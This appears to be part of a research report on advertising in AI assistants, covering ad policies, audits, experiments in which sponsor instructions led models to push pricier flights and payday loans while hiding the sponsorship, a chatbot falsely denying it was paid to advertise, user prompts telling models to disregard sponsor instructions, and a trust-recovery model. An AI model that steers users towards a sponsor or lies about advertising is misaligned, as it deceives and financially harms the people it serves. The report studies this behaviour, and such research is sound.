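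OpenAI has not changed its promise about answers since January, but it has changed other rules. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company began to accept some health and finance advertisements in August, and that it had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Under OpenAI's original statement, a health company's advertisement still could not appear beside a conversation about someone's illness.

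OpenAI's financial interest in what users buy has probably grown too. Advertisers could at first pay for views or clicks. They can now aim campaigns at results such as purchases and measure those results with OpenAI's tools. A biased answer could therefore be worth more to the company, though this doesn't mean its answers are biased.

Most answers carry no ads. Rijo (2026) reports in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* that Adthena, a marketing-data company, found ads on 4.47% of American queries. Search Engine Journal reports that another company, SE Ranking, found them on 25.94% of 50,006 prompts, but all of these prompts had a commercial purpose. A question about headphones does too, so the shopper might have about a one-in-four chance of seeing an ad.

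Search Engine Land reports that about 14% of the advertisements in SE Ranking's data had practically nothing to do with the prompt. For example, a question about newspaper subscriptions brought up an advertisement for an electricity supplier. An irrelevant advertisement may annoy users, but they are unlikely to mistake it for the assistant's advice.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, discusses who sees advertisements on ChatGPT. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by the same three researchers and Ro Encarnación. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people with different incomes and racial or ethnic backgrounds, then held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements.

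Lower-income accounts were more likely to receive advertisements, regardless of race. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so an extra $50,000 would lower them by nearly two thirds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The advertisers' choices or OpenAI's matching system could be responsible, even if neither deliberately targets poorer people.

Knowing who sees advertisements is not enough to show whether they affect an assistant's answers. Researchers could test for an effect by asking the same shopping questions on plans with and without advertisements, before and after a company starts to advertise, and counting how often the answers recommend its products. If recommendations rose only on the plans with advertisements, there would be reason to suspect that the advertising influenced them.

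Because a chatbot's answers vary, the test would have to be large. If answers normally recommended the product 20% of the time, researchers would need about 2,100 answers in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point rise. The test would not detect any bias that OpenAI applied equally to paying users.

Neither the audit nor the published experiments on sponsored recommendations show that a large assistant has secretly changed its answers to favour a vendor. This is weak reassurance, because the experiments were not designed to detect this.

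### Other providers and other sellers

Providers have taken different positions on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compared their official statements in May 2026. Microsoft sold advertisements and separated them from Copilot's response. Google sold them in its AI search results. Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertisements and that its responses would not be influenced by advertisers or include product placements users hadn't asked for.

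Google had not yet put advertisements in its separate Gemini app in January, according to Fortune (2026). A provider can also earn advertising money from conversations without showing ads beside them. Meta, for example, uses people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising (*Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). An assistant funded this way might still recommend the cheaper headphones, and the user might object only to how her data was used. The same paper mentions an American bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

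These promises mostly concern the providers' own products. Travel sites, shops and banks also build assistants on the same models and write their own instructions for them. Assistants that carry out tasks can also receive ads from outside tools, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that supply such ads. So a provider could keep its promise while a user still received advice that someone else had paid to influence.

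### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

Wu and colleagues published their tests of a flight-booking assistant in April 2026. In the main experiment, they named three sponsoring airlines in the system prompt. Depending on the trial, they told the model to "prioritize" the sponsors' flights, guide customers towards them, or follow company guidelines that favoured them.

The customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model saw two flights with similar schedules, one from a sponsor at $1,200–1,500 and one from another airline at $500–699. It also received a detail about the customer, such as being a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. The researchers tested 23 models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

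Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of trials. That flight typically cost about 2.25 times as much as the alternative, based on the midpoints of Wu and colleagues' price ranges ($1,350 and about $600), though they describe it as almost twice as expensive. A large majority of the other models also recommended it, at widely varying rates.

Models recommended the expensive flight more often to better-off customers. Maier and colleagues quote average rates from the study of 64.1% for these customers and 48.6% for the others. But the better-off customers wanted to go to a concert, see friends or take a holiday, while the others were travelling because of urgent problems, such as a relative whose care had fallen through. Some of the difference may therefore reflect sympathy for people in trouble, or a learned imitation of it.

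On average, reasoning widened the difference, lowering the rate by 9 points for worse-off customers and raising it by 17.5 points for better-off ones. Reasoning may help a model work out which customers it can push towards the expensive flight, but it does not seem to make the model more loyal in general.

Wu and colleagues also told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They described the models' choices with an equation, which can be written as:

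log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = baseline − *β* × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + *γ* × commission in dollars

A higher *β* means that the model recommends the sponsored flight less when the extra cost is a large share of the customer's money, and a higher *γ* means that it recommends the flight more when the company earns a larger commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. On a comparable scale, Gemini 3 Pro had a *β* of 2.57 and a *γ* of only 0.01.

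Maier and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. The table shows how often it recommended the sponsored flight.

| | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% commission | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% commission | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% commission | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The size of the commission made almost no difference to how hard the model pushed the sponsored flight. It held back mainly when the customer couldn't pay for the flight. A human agent who wanted the money should have pushed harder for 20% than for 1%, so the model seems to have been following an instruction rather than pursuing a profit. This bears on betrayal because it suggests that any selfish motive belongs to the company that wrote the instruction.

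Models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight in an average of 21.4% of trials when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% when she could afford neither. Some of these models may not have connected the price with her bank balance, but a customer who followed their advice would still go into debt.

### Interruptions, omissions and payday loans

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. The researchers checked whether the model still brought up the sponsored flight, whether it praised that flight more highly, and whether it left out the price or the sponsorship. In a third experiment, the instructions asked the model to promote sponsors when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Some users wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors sold study tools. Others needed money for rent, car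 repairs or a relative's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans.

The table shows results for four of the newer models. The first three rows come from trials with reasoning and average the figures for better-off and worse-off customers.

| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brought up the sponsored flight | 100% | 94% | 80% | 63%* |
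| If so, described it more favourably | 95% | 31% | 19% | 0% |
| If so, did not disclose the sponsorship | 37% | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Promoted a study tool | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Promoted a payday lender | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

*Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues give figures that average 39%.

The researchers found no false statements about either flight. Models omitted the price in 21% of cases on average, and the sponsorship in 65%. A customer could therefore usually see that the other flight cost more, but often had no way of knowing why the assistant had mentioned it.

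No model was consistently loyal or disloyal to users. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted a payday lender and did not praise the sponsored flight, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left study tools out of its maths answers but promoted the lenders. A user who knew how an assistant handled one kind of conflict could still misjudge how it would handle another.

The instructions may have discouraged disclosure in some trials. Models that answered without reasoning had to reply to the customer "without adding anything else", and a note about sponsorship might count as an addition. But concealment was still common in the trials with reasoning, which did not include those words.

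It was also hard to make the models loyal to customers by instructing them. When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. The system prompt still contained the request to favour sponsors, so the instructions conflicted. A company that wants a loyal assistant should probably remove that request instead of adding an instruction to counter it.

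These results show what the models did when researchers gave them a sponsor's instructions, not how any airline, shop or AI company treats its customers. A large assistant whose provider gives it no such instructions might never behave this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also replaced GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus with newer models, so the percentages no longer compare current products. The experiment is still useful evidence that a company could have biased an assistant's advice with one ordinary sentence of instructions.

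### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on ten models that anyone could download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%. The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message.

| Added request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
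|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most successful request combined the table, which the paper's title credits for the result, with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone did nearly as well on the downloadable models. Asking for independent advice was much less effective. Users seem to be better off telling an assistant exactly how to choose than asking it to be on their side.

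This defence can't reveal options the model never received. Both flights were in the material it was given, so it only had to compare them fairly. If a shopping site removed the $100 headphones from the list before the assistant saw it, a table would show only the $140 pair and its more expensive rivals. The defence also requires the shopper to suspect a problem or be in the habit of asking this way.

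The exact rates call for some caution because they depend on which language model classified the answers. Reclassifying the same answers with other models raised the average for the downloadable models from 47% to 65% or 71%, though the effect of the added requests changed by less than 5 points. Maier and colleagues also seem to have compared different units when they say that their baseline for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.81) closely matches the original (0.86). Their figure is in log-odds and equals a probability of about 69%, while the original appears to be a probability of 86%.

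Their payday-loan test produced even higher rates than the original. Lenders' names or similar terms appeared in 958 of 1,000 answers from the downloadable models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. These counts included answers that mentioned a lender only to warn against it. After checking 30 answers, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted in this way, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate several times higher. Even then, the true figure would be very high. People who urgently need money are also unlikely to ask for a neutral comparison first.

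### Advertisements that users don't notice

Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people, who thought they were assessing its personality. The system identified the topic of each request, profiled the user from her messages, and chose one of ten products for that topic at random. It then prompted the language model to work the product into its answer.

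Some participants used a chatbot without advertisements, some saw unlabelled advertisements, and some saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the weaker GPT-3.5. Everyone completed tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, then used the chatbot as they liked for a few minutes.

Depending on the version, 67–88% of those who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn simply because they were popular and trustworthy, and others mistook the sponsored links for references. Among the roughly 60 people whose answers included the label, 29 did not notice it and four clicked on it.

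Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements in its answers than without advertisements. Labelling the advertisements lowered its ratings, though it still scored higher on those two qualities than the version without advertisements. Each group had about 30 people, so these differences may be partly due to chance. They do suggest that low user ratings would not be a reliable sign of hidden advertising, because satisfaction could rise when a provider adds it.

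Participants were much less pleased when they recognised the advertising or the questionnaire asked about it. Some called it manipulative or intrusive, and one said they "actually felt angered and felt tricked". Across all versions, including the one without advertisements, 26 people named manipulation as a drawback of advertising through chatbots. Another 22 said advertisements or product placement had reduced their trust in the chatbot.

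One participant, whose complaint came particularly close to describing betrayal, had asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it had said no. "It LIED to me," the participant wrote. Most users never ask this, but those who do are likely to care most about the answer. A false denial would give them evidence that the chatbot is dishonest, in addition to an advertisement they didn't want.

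About 18 people questioned the chatbot about its advertising or asked it to stop. GPT-4o usually complied, but GPT-3.5 had trouble leaving the products out. In one case, the chatbot added a mention of the design service Canva to a teacher's cover letter. This goes beyond bad advice because it presents the sponsor's message as the user's own words.

The experiment cannot show how far trust falls when users discover the advertising, because participants rated the chatbot's credibility only before the questionnaire mentioned it. The researchers also excluded people who withdrew on learning the study's real purpose, and these may have been among the most offended. The products were chosen at random, so nobody had been steered towards a worse deal for a commission. Shoppers who lost money that way would have a stronger reason to be angry.

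### Reactions to real advertising

OpenAI reported on 26 March that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the advertisements. It did not say how it measured trust or whether it compared people who had seen advertisements with people who had not. An average over all users could hide a sizeable reaction among those who had seen them. If one user in ten had seen an advertisement and trust among them fell by 5 points, the average would fall by only half a point.

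The test was also only about six weeks old. If users lose trust gradually, or only after an advertisement leads to a bad purchase, the loss might not have appeared yet. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish good news. Still, the report is plausible, because people are used to labelled advertisements on free services and OpenAI had announced these beforehand.

In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, a survey by the market-research company Forrester, 83% of 409 people who used AI tools to answer questions said they would keep using free versions despite advertisements. Another 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. But respondents disliked advertisements that blurred the line between information and paid promotion, so their tolerance may depend on OpenAI keeping the two separate, as it promises. They were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do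 badly.

An honest advertising label can still reduce trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted an AI less when an advertising disclosure accompanied a product they had explicitly asked for, because the AI seemed less neutral. Clients of human advisers reacted to disclosures in the same way. A provider that looked only at trust ratings might decide to make its labels less noticeable.

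All of these reactions were to advertising that a company disclosed, or to a short experiment with an unfamiliar chatbot. They cannot show how people would react if they learned that an assistant they had used for months had been hiding a vendor's influence. OpenAI's announcements also do not include the number of people who cancelled a plan, used ChatGPT less or moved to a competitor after advertisements arrived.

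The option to turn advertisements off could provide better evidence, because free users who choose it give up some of their daily messages. A user who does this minds the advertisements more than she values those messages. OpenAI could compare how many people choose the option before and after a news story about biased advice. If many more chose it afterward without having seen more advertisements themselves, the story would be the likely cause.

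## The predicted course of trust after an assistant is caught serving a vendor

Nobody has yet caught a large AI assistant secretly favouring a vendor, so forecasts of how users would react have to rely on a model and on similar cases. The model here follows the headphone shopper's belief that her assistant is loyal rather than captured, where captured means that its provider has set it to favour whoever pays. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

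The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how an adviser whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by being consistently useful, and when the adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation.

### How belief falls and recovers

Suppose the shopper starts out 95% sure that the assistant is loyal, which is odds of 19 to 1. When a sponsored product competes with an equally good cheaper one, a captured assistant recommends the expensive product 60% of the time, while a loyal assistant does so by mistake 5% of the time. She buys the $140 headphones, then finds the $100 pair and doesn't know why the assistant recommended the more expensive one.

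Bayes' rule says how far her belief should move. She multiplies her odds by the chance of this evidence from a loyal assistant, divided by its chance from a captured one:

19 × (0.05 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 1.58

Odds of 1.58 to 1 are a probability of about 61%. She is suspicious, but still thinks a mistake is more likely.

Now suppose a news story reports apparent proof of a commission. The proof could be mistaken, so assume a loyal assistant would make the same recommendation and face the same apparent proof 0.5% of the time. Her odds that the assistant is loyal become 19 × (0.005 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.16, and her belief in its loyalty falls to about 14%.

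Trust recovers slowly because a captured assistant usually looks clean. Many questions involve no sponsor, and the user can't always see a bias when there is one. Suppose a loyal assistant looks clean in 95% of interactions and a captured one in 90%. Each clean interaction then multiplies her odds that the assistant is loyal by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. She needs 33 clean interactions in a row to get from 61% back to 90%, and 75 to get back from 14%.

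A loyal assistant is unlikely to produce 75 clean results in a row, since 5% of its results look bad. Each bad result halves her odds that the assistant is loyal and cancels about 13 clean ones. With these setbacks, a completely loyal assistant would need an average of about 100 interactions to get back to 90% in the unexplained case, and about 240 after proof of a commission.

Her trust would recover much faster if she could compare prices whenever a sponsored product was among the options. A captured assistant would pass that check only 40% of the time, so three passes would be enough in the unexplained case and five after proof.

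By this calculation, even a shopper who cares only about money and feels no anger or dread would take a long time to trust the assistant again. Slow recovery alone is therefore not evidence of betrayal aversion.

### Adding a betrayal cost

With a betrayal cost, the shopper has to be surer of the assistant's loyalty before she uses it to choose a purchase. As before, its help is worth $10 to her and a bad recommendation costs her $40. Her expected loss is $2 with a loyal assistant and $24 with a captured one. If betrayal costs her nothing extra, using the assistant is worthwhile when she thinks it is at least 64% likely to be loyal.

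The trust games suggested a betrayal cost of perhaps $6 for a loss of this size when a person is responsible. Adding this $6 to each overpayment caused by a captured assistant raises her expected loss to $27.60 and her required belief to 69%.

| Clean interactions needed | After an unexplained overpayment | After proof of a commission |
|---|---|---|
| To use it for purchases again, no betrayal cost (64%) | 2 | 45 |
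| To use it for purchases again, $6 betrayal cost (69%) | 7 | 49 |
| To return to 90% belief | 33 | 75 |

Both kinds of shopper immediately stop asking for purchase advice once they have proof of a commission. Betrayal aversion delays their return by only four interactions, which would be very hard to detect in a company's usage figures. Its relative effect is larger when shoppers only suspect a commission.

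The calculation also assumes that she keeps seeing what the assistant does. If she still asks it for recipes, she will see some clean interactions, but if she deletes it, her belief will stay at 14%. Mild betrayal aversion could therefore have a lasting effect if it leads her to delete the assistant instead of using it less.

Whom a user blames affects how far her distrust extends. If she blames the provider, she trusts all its assistants less, including new models. If betrayal by an assistant bothers her as much as betrayal by a person, she needs to be 69% sure of the provider before she takes purchase advice from any of them, compared with 64% if the betrayal itself doesn't bother her. In the latter case, she treats the provider like any other unreliable supplier, though she may still want it fined.

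If the user blames the machine, her trust in a replacement can start again near 95%. If she feels no betrayal aversion toward the old assistant, she would see it as a faulty product, and a repair and a refund might satisfy her. If she is as averse to betrayal by an assistant as by a person, she might refuse to go back to it at odds she would accept from an assistant that makes mistakes but hasn't betrayed her.

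Users seem more likely to blame the provider than the assistant. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites earlier findings that people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the firms that used them. It also cites an argument by Stuart and Kneer that people look for a human to hold responsible when an AI causes harm. How much the betrayal itself would add to users' reaction is much less certain, because the experiment that found no measurable aversion to a self-interested algorithm never mentioned a company.

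### Six predictions

The predictions below assume that a credible news story reveals a hidden commission at a widely used assistant.

| | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting | A minority leave within weeks, and more drift away over the following year | Moderate |
| Complaints | They jump at once and fade while people are still leaving | Moderate |
| Heavy users | They complain more than light users, but a good remedy wins more of them back | Weak |
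| Spillover | Rivals that seem to have the same incentives lose some trust, while those that don't gain users | Conflicting |
| Apology | It calms some people but does little to restore reliance on purchase advice | Moderate |
| Outside verification | It restores more trust than anything the provider says about itself | Weak |

The best evidence on users quitting comes from Honey, a PayPal-owned browser extension that looks for discount codes at online checkouts. Honey earns a commission when users buy from partner shops and gives part of it back as rewards, according to Fortune (2024). On 22 December 2024, the YouTube channel MegaLag accused Honey of promising users the best codes while letting partner shops decide which codes users saw, and of taking commissions that belonged to the video creators who had sent customers to the shops. In one test that PPC Land describes, Honey collected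 a $35 commission and gave the user rewards worth 89 cents. PayPal responded that Honey followed industry rules and saved shoppers money whenever possible.

Honey had about 20 million Chrome users before the video. It lost around 3 million almost immediately, then 9to5Google noticed a small rebound. Honey was down to 14 million users by July 2025 and 12 million by the end of the year, according to 9to5Google's *Honey has lost 8 million Chrome users in the past year*. So most of the loss came after the initial drop, and it continued even though Google had restricted such extensions and Honey had changed some of its practices.

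This looks like the growing avoidance that Grégoire and colleagues found among online complainers, but there are other explanations. Creators who thought Honey had taken their money presumably stopped advertising it, so fewer new users replaced those who would have left anyway. Without figures for a similar extension that had no scandal, nobody can say how many of the 8 million left because of the accusations. Notably, 12 million users stayed.

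Counting cancellations would miss people who keep an assistant but tell it less. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a Zappi survey in which some users said they would be less willing to use personalisation if their assistant introduced advertising.

Users of an AI assistant can react quickly. On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT to the Pentagon for classified work, effectively replacing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the government. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often as the day before, an increase of 295% (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

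These percentages are a poor measure of how many people left. If one user in a thousand normally uninstalls the app each day, quadrupling that rate brings it to only 0.4%. The deal also offended people's political values and did not give them worse advice, so it was not a betrayal in the sense used here. But the reaction suggests that a provider's conduct can set off complaints and departures within a day, even when the product hasn't changed.

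There is less evidence that people would pay to punish an AI. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports that in the ultimatum game, the lowest offer responders would accept averaged 4.17 when ChatGPT made it and 4.12 when a person did. The difference is tiny, and a rejection took money from the human the AI was playing for. Complaining online takes little effort and almost no money, so users could post many bad reviews even if they would pay very little to punish the AI.

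The belief model predicts that heavy users will be more forgiving than ordinary users. Suppose that 31 more clean interactions have raised a heavy user's belief from 95% to 99%. After the same proof of a commission, her belief falls only to 45%, and she needs 14 clean interactions to reach the 64% threshold, compared with 45 for the ordinary user. In the marketing research, however, close customers felt more betrayed and became avoidant faster.

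Both could be true if heavy users are angrier but also have better reasons to expect good advice in future. But in Sobel's account, an adviser who plans to profit from trust later has a reason to be useful now, so a long clean record may be less reassuring than it looks. And a heavy user who never compared prices has little evidence that the assistant's record is clean. The prediction that heavy users will complain more but respond well to a remedy comes entirely from research on ordinary companies.

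Evidence is mixed on spillover, where one assistant's misconduct lowers people's opinion of others like it. Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments in which an assistant deliberately installed malicious software at work and used the damage as an excuse to fall behind. In one, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and was either an AI or a human. Participants who read about the AI's misconduct thought worse of AIs in general, but those who read about the human's did not think worse of humans in general. The choice of categories may explain this difference as much as anything specific to AI, since "humans" includes the participants and everyone they know. In the other experiment, which compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants, the spillover did not differ significantly between the two.

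Behaviour may not follow these attitudes. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises 21 studies that Roberts, Levine and Risen conducted with nearly 12,000 people. Participants were less willing to trust the next person after one let them down, but their trust did not fall after an algorithm kept all their money. Roberts suggests that people don't lump AI agents together because they don't see dealing with them as social. The finding may not extend to assistants that earn money from advertising, because they have a business model in common, while the algorithms in a laboratory game share neither a business model nor an owner.

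Trust may also depend on how people learn about the misconduct. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people rated an AI's advice before and after researchers told them about its manipulation. About half had used an interface designed to expose manipulative tactics. Among the others, the average accuracy rating fell from 4.91 to 3.93, but belief that AI has users' best interests at heart hardly changed (4.60 to 4.54). Among those who had used the interface, that belief fell from 4.61 to 4.18. A user who catches her own assistant serving a vendor may therefore become warier of AI in general than one who reads about someone else's assistant doing so.

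In the Pentagon episode, Claude overtook its rival ChatGPT as the most popular app in the American app store, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). But Anthropic was on the other side of the same dispute, so users had an unusually clear reason to distinguish the two companies. A commission scandal would provide such a contrast only if some rivals could credibly say they took no money from vendors.

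An apology has no effect in the belief model, because a provider that means to keep serving the vendor can apologise as easily as one that has changed. This fits the trust-game experiment in which an apology without a promise or compensation had no clear effect. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes one study in which no repair strategy fully restored trust in a robot's integrity. In another, by Bai and Chen, a robot regained the most trust by blaming outside causes and the least by blaming its own lack of integrity. Blaming outside causes would therefore be the provider's most effective excuse, but it would be false if the provider had chosen to serve the vendor.

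*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users generally prefer apologies that explain what happened, but it studied mistakes rather than betrayals. Explaining a hidden commission would confirm the user's worst suspicion. The explanation could still help if it came with something hard to fake, such as refunds for everyone who overpaid.

An outside audit can raise a shopper's belief that the assistant is loyal much more than an apology can. Suppose an auditor would pass 95% of loyal assistants and only 10% of captured ones. One pass multiplies her odds by 9.5, as much as 42 clean interactions would, and raises her belief from 14% to 60%. A second, independent pass would raise it to 93%. But if she suspects that half of captured assistants would pass, perhaps because the provider chose the auditor, one pass has the same effect as only 12 clean interactions and raises her belief to just 23%.

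Such audits are becoming possible. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) introduced a tool for measuring whether AI travel agents steer customers towards bookings that pay higher commissions. Liu pointed out that nobody could yet measure this for any particular agent in use. There seems to be no experiment on whether users who left an assistant come back when it passes an audit, so the case for verification is based mainly on arithmetic.

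### What could mute the response

Users can't react to a commission they don't know about, and the experiments on hidden advertising found that many people don't notice it. Even knowing about a conflict of interest may change little. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One was better whatever the market did, but the fees made this hard to see. Some people got advice from a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote one of the funds, and others from a human adviser who earned a £2.50 commission if they chose the promoted fund.

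| Advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|
| No advice | 64% |
| Chatbot, no conflict mentioned | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank that earns a bonus | 35% |
| Human adviser who earns a commission | 49% |

The bank was another participant, who received a real bonus when the chatbot succeeded. Investors knew that their choice could earn the bank a bonus, but this made no clear difference to the chatbot's influence. They did not know which fund paid the bonus, though they could have guessed from the recommendation. The stakes were also low, since someone who put the maximum into the worse fund ended up with only about 2% less than in the better one.

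The experiment doesn't show that people are more forgiving of an AI's conflict of interest than of a person's. The human advisers always had a disclosed commission, so there is no way to tell whether investors discounted their advice for that reason or just found the chatbot more persuasive. The investors also had no bad experience to react to, unlike a shopper who reads that she has already overpaid.

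Other evidence suggests that a profit motive can count against an AI more than against a person. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* cites a 2026 study by Farmer and Harding, which found that explicit signs of a profit motive could reduce what people would pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to those recommended by a person.

Habit is another reason to expect a mild response. Some of the 12 million people who still had Honey at the end of 2025 may have heard the accusations but kept it for the occasional discount. Others had probably forgotten it was installed. An assistant that someone opens every day is harder to forget but also harder to give up, especially if it has stored months of conversations and preferences.

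People may also underestimate what they would gain by switching. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, let participants pay to choose between two product recommendation algorithms. They were willing to pay for the better one, but less than it was worth. But users who want to leave can turn to a company they already know. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among their three most trusted platforms. For Google's Gemini, the equivalent figure was 60%.

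Finally, many users may never have expected loyalty. ASD Online's *AI Shopping's Two-Tier Future* reports a PSE Consulting survey of 4,250 consumers, in which 43% said they would use a free shopping assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations, and 27% said they would pay for an impartial one. In the belief model, a shopper who starts out only 50% sure of the assistant's loyalty is already below the 64% threshold, so she checks prices or doesn't ask it. Proof of a commission lowers her belief to about 1%, but her behaviour hardly changes.

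A user who stays calm doesn't necessarily approve. She may have tolerated advertising that she assumed was labelled and still object to a commission that the provider hid. Companies usually survey users about such advertising.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have tested several parts of the problem separately. In *Effects of Algorithm Aversion and Betrayal Aversion on Trust in AI*, Takagi, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the minimum acceptable probabilities (MAPs) of 284 people whose partner was a person or an AI that chose either deliberately or at random. Neither the type of partner nor the way it chose affected the MAPs, and people were more willing to rely on every type of partner than on an equivalent lottery. Tan and colleagues followed trust in human and AI partners over 20 rounds, Schweitzer and colleagues followed its recovery after lies, and Greubel and colleagues included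 a commission in their study. But nobody seems to have combined a hidden commission, a choice between human and AI agents, and a chance to punish the agent and later return to it.

A suitable experiment would have six groups, one for each combination of agent (human or AI) and cause of bad choices (chance, an error or a hidden commission). The agent would choose products for participants. In each round, a participant could take a sure $3 or use the agent, earning $5 from a good choice and $1 from a bad one. The agent would work for a provider, played by another participant. In the commission groups, the provider would have agreed beforehand to bias the agent for a vendor's money. The researchers could recruit providers in advance and use those who agreed, so that the researchers never had to lie to participants about the commission.

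Before the first round, each participant would state her minimum acceptable probability (MAP), knowing what would cause any bad choice. Quercia's table of yes-or-no decisions would be a good way to elicit it, since it reduces mistakes. The difference in MAP between the commission and chance groups would measure betrayal aversion, and the difference between the error and chance groups would show whether people dislike incompetence in the same way. Comparing the human and AI versions would show whether betrayal aversion is weaker toward a machine.

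Everyone would then lose the same amount and learn why. Next, each participant could spend up to $2 of her own money to cut the earnings of the provider or the agent, with each dollar cutting them by $3. The researchers would reveal these decisions only after the last round, so participants could not use them to make the agent behave better. The agent's earnings would go to nobody, so anyone who paid to reduce them would be punishing only the agent. Money spent against the provider would show whether participants blame the company for what its agent did.

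For the next 20 rounds, the agent would choose well 90% of the time in every group. Half the participants would be told this figure. If those who had lost money to a commission still used the agent less than those who had lost it to chance, pessimism about the odds could not easily explain the difference. The other half would have to learn the odds, and would bet a small sum each round on whether the agent's next choice would be good, which would show how fast their beliefs recovered. Some of this half would see the agent's choices even in rounds when they didn't use it. The rest would see nothing in those rounds, like a customer who has left. Comparing the two would show how much of a lasting loss of trust comes from no longer seeing the agent's choices.

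Participants should not know in advance which round is the last, or they may expect the agent to cheat at the end. Schweitzer and colleagues dealt with this by promising at least seven rounds and announcing the final one just before it began.

If MAPs vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 130 people per group to detect a 7-point difference between two groups. It would need about 260 per group, or roughly 1,500 across all six, to detect that the effect of a commission is 7 points larger for a human than for an AI. Greubel and colleagues recruited more than twice that number online.
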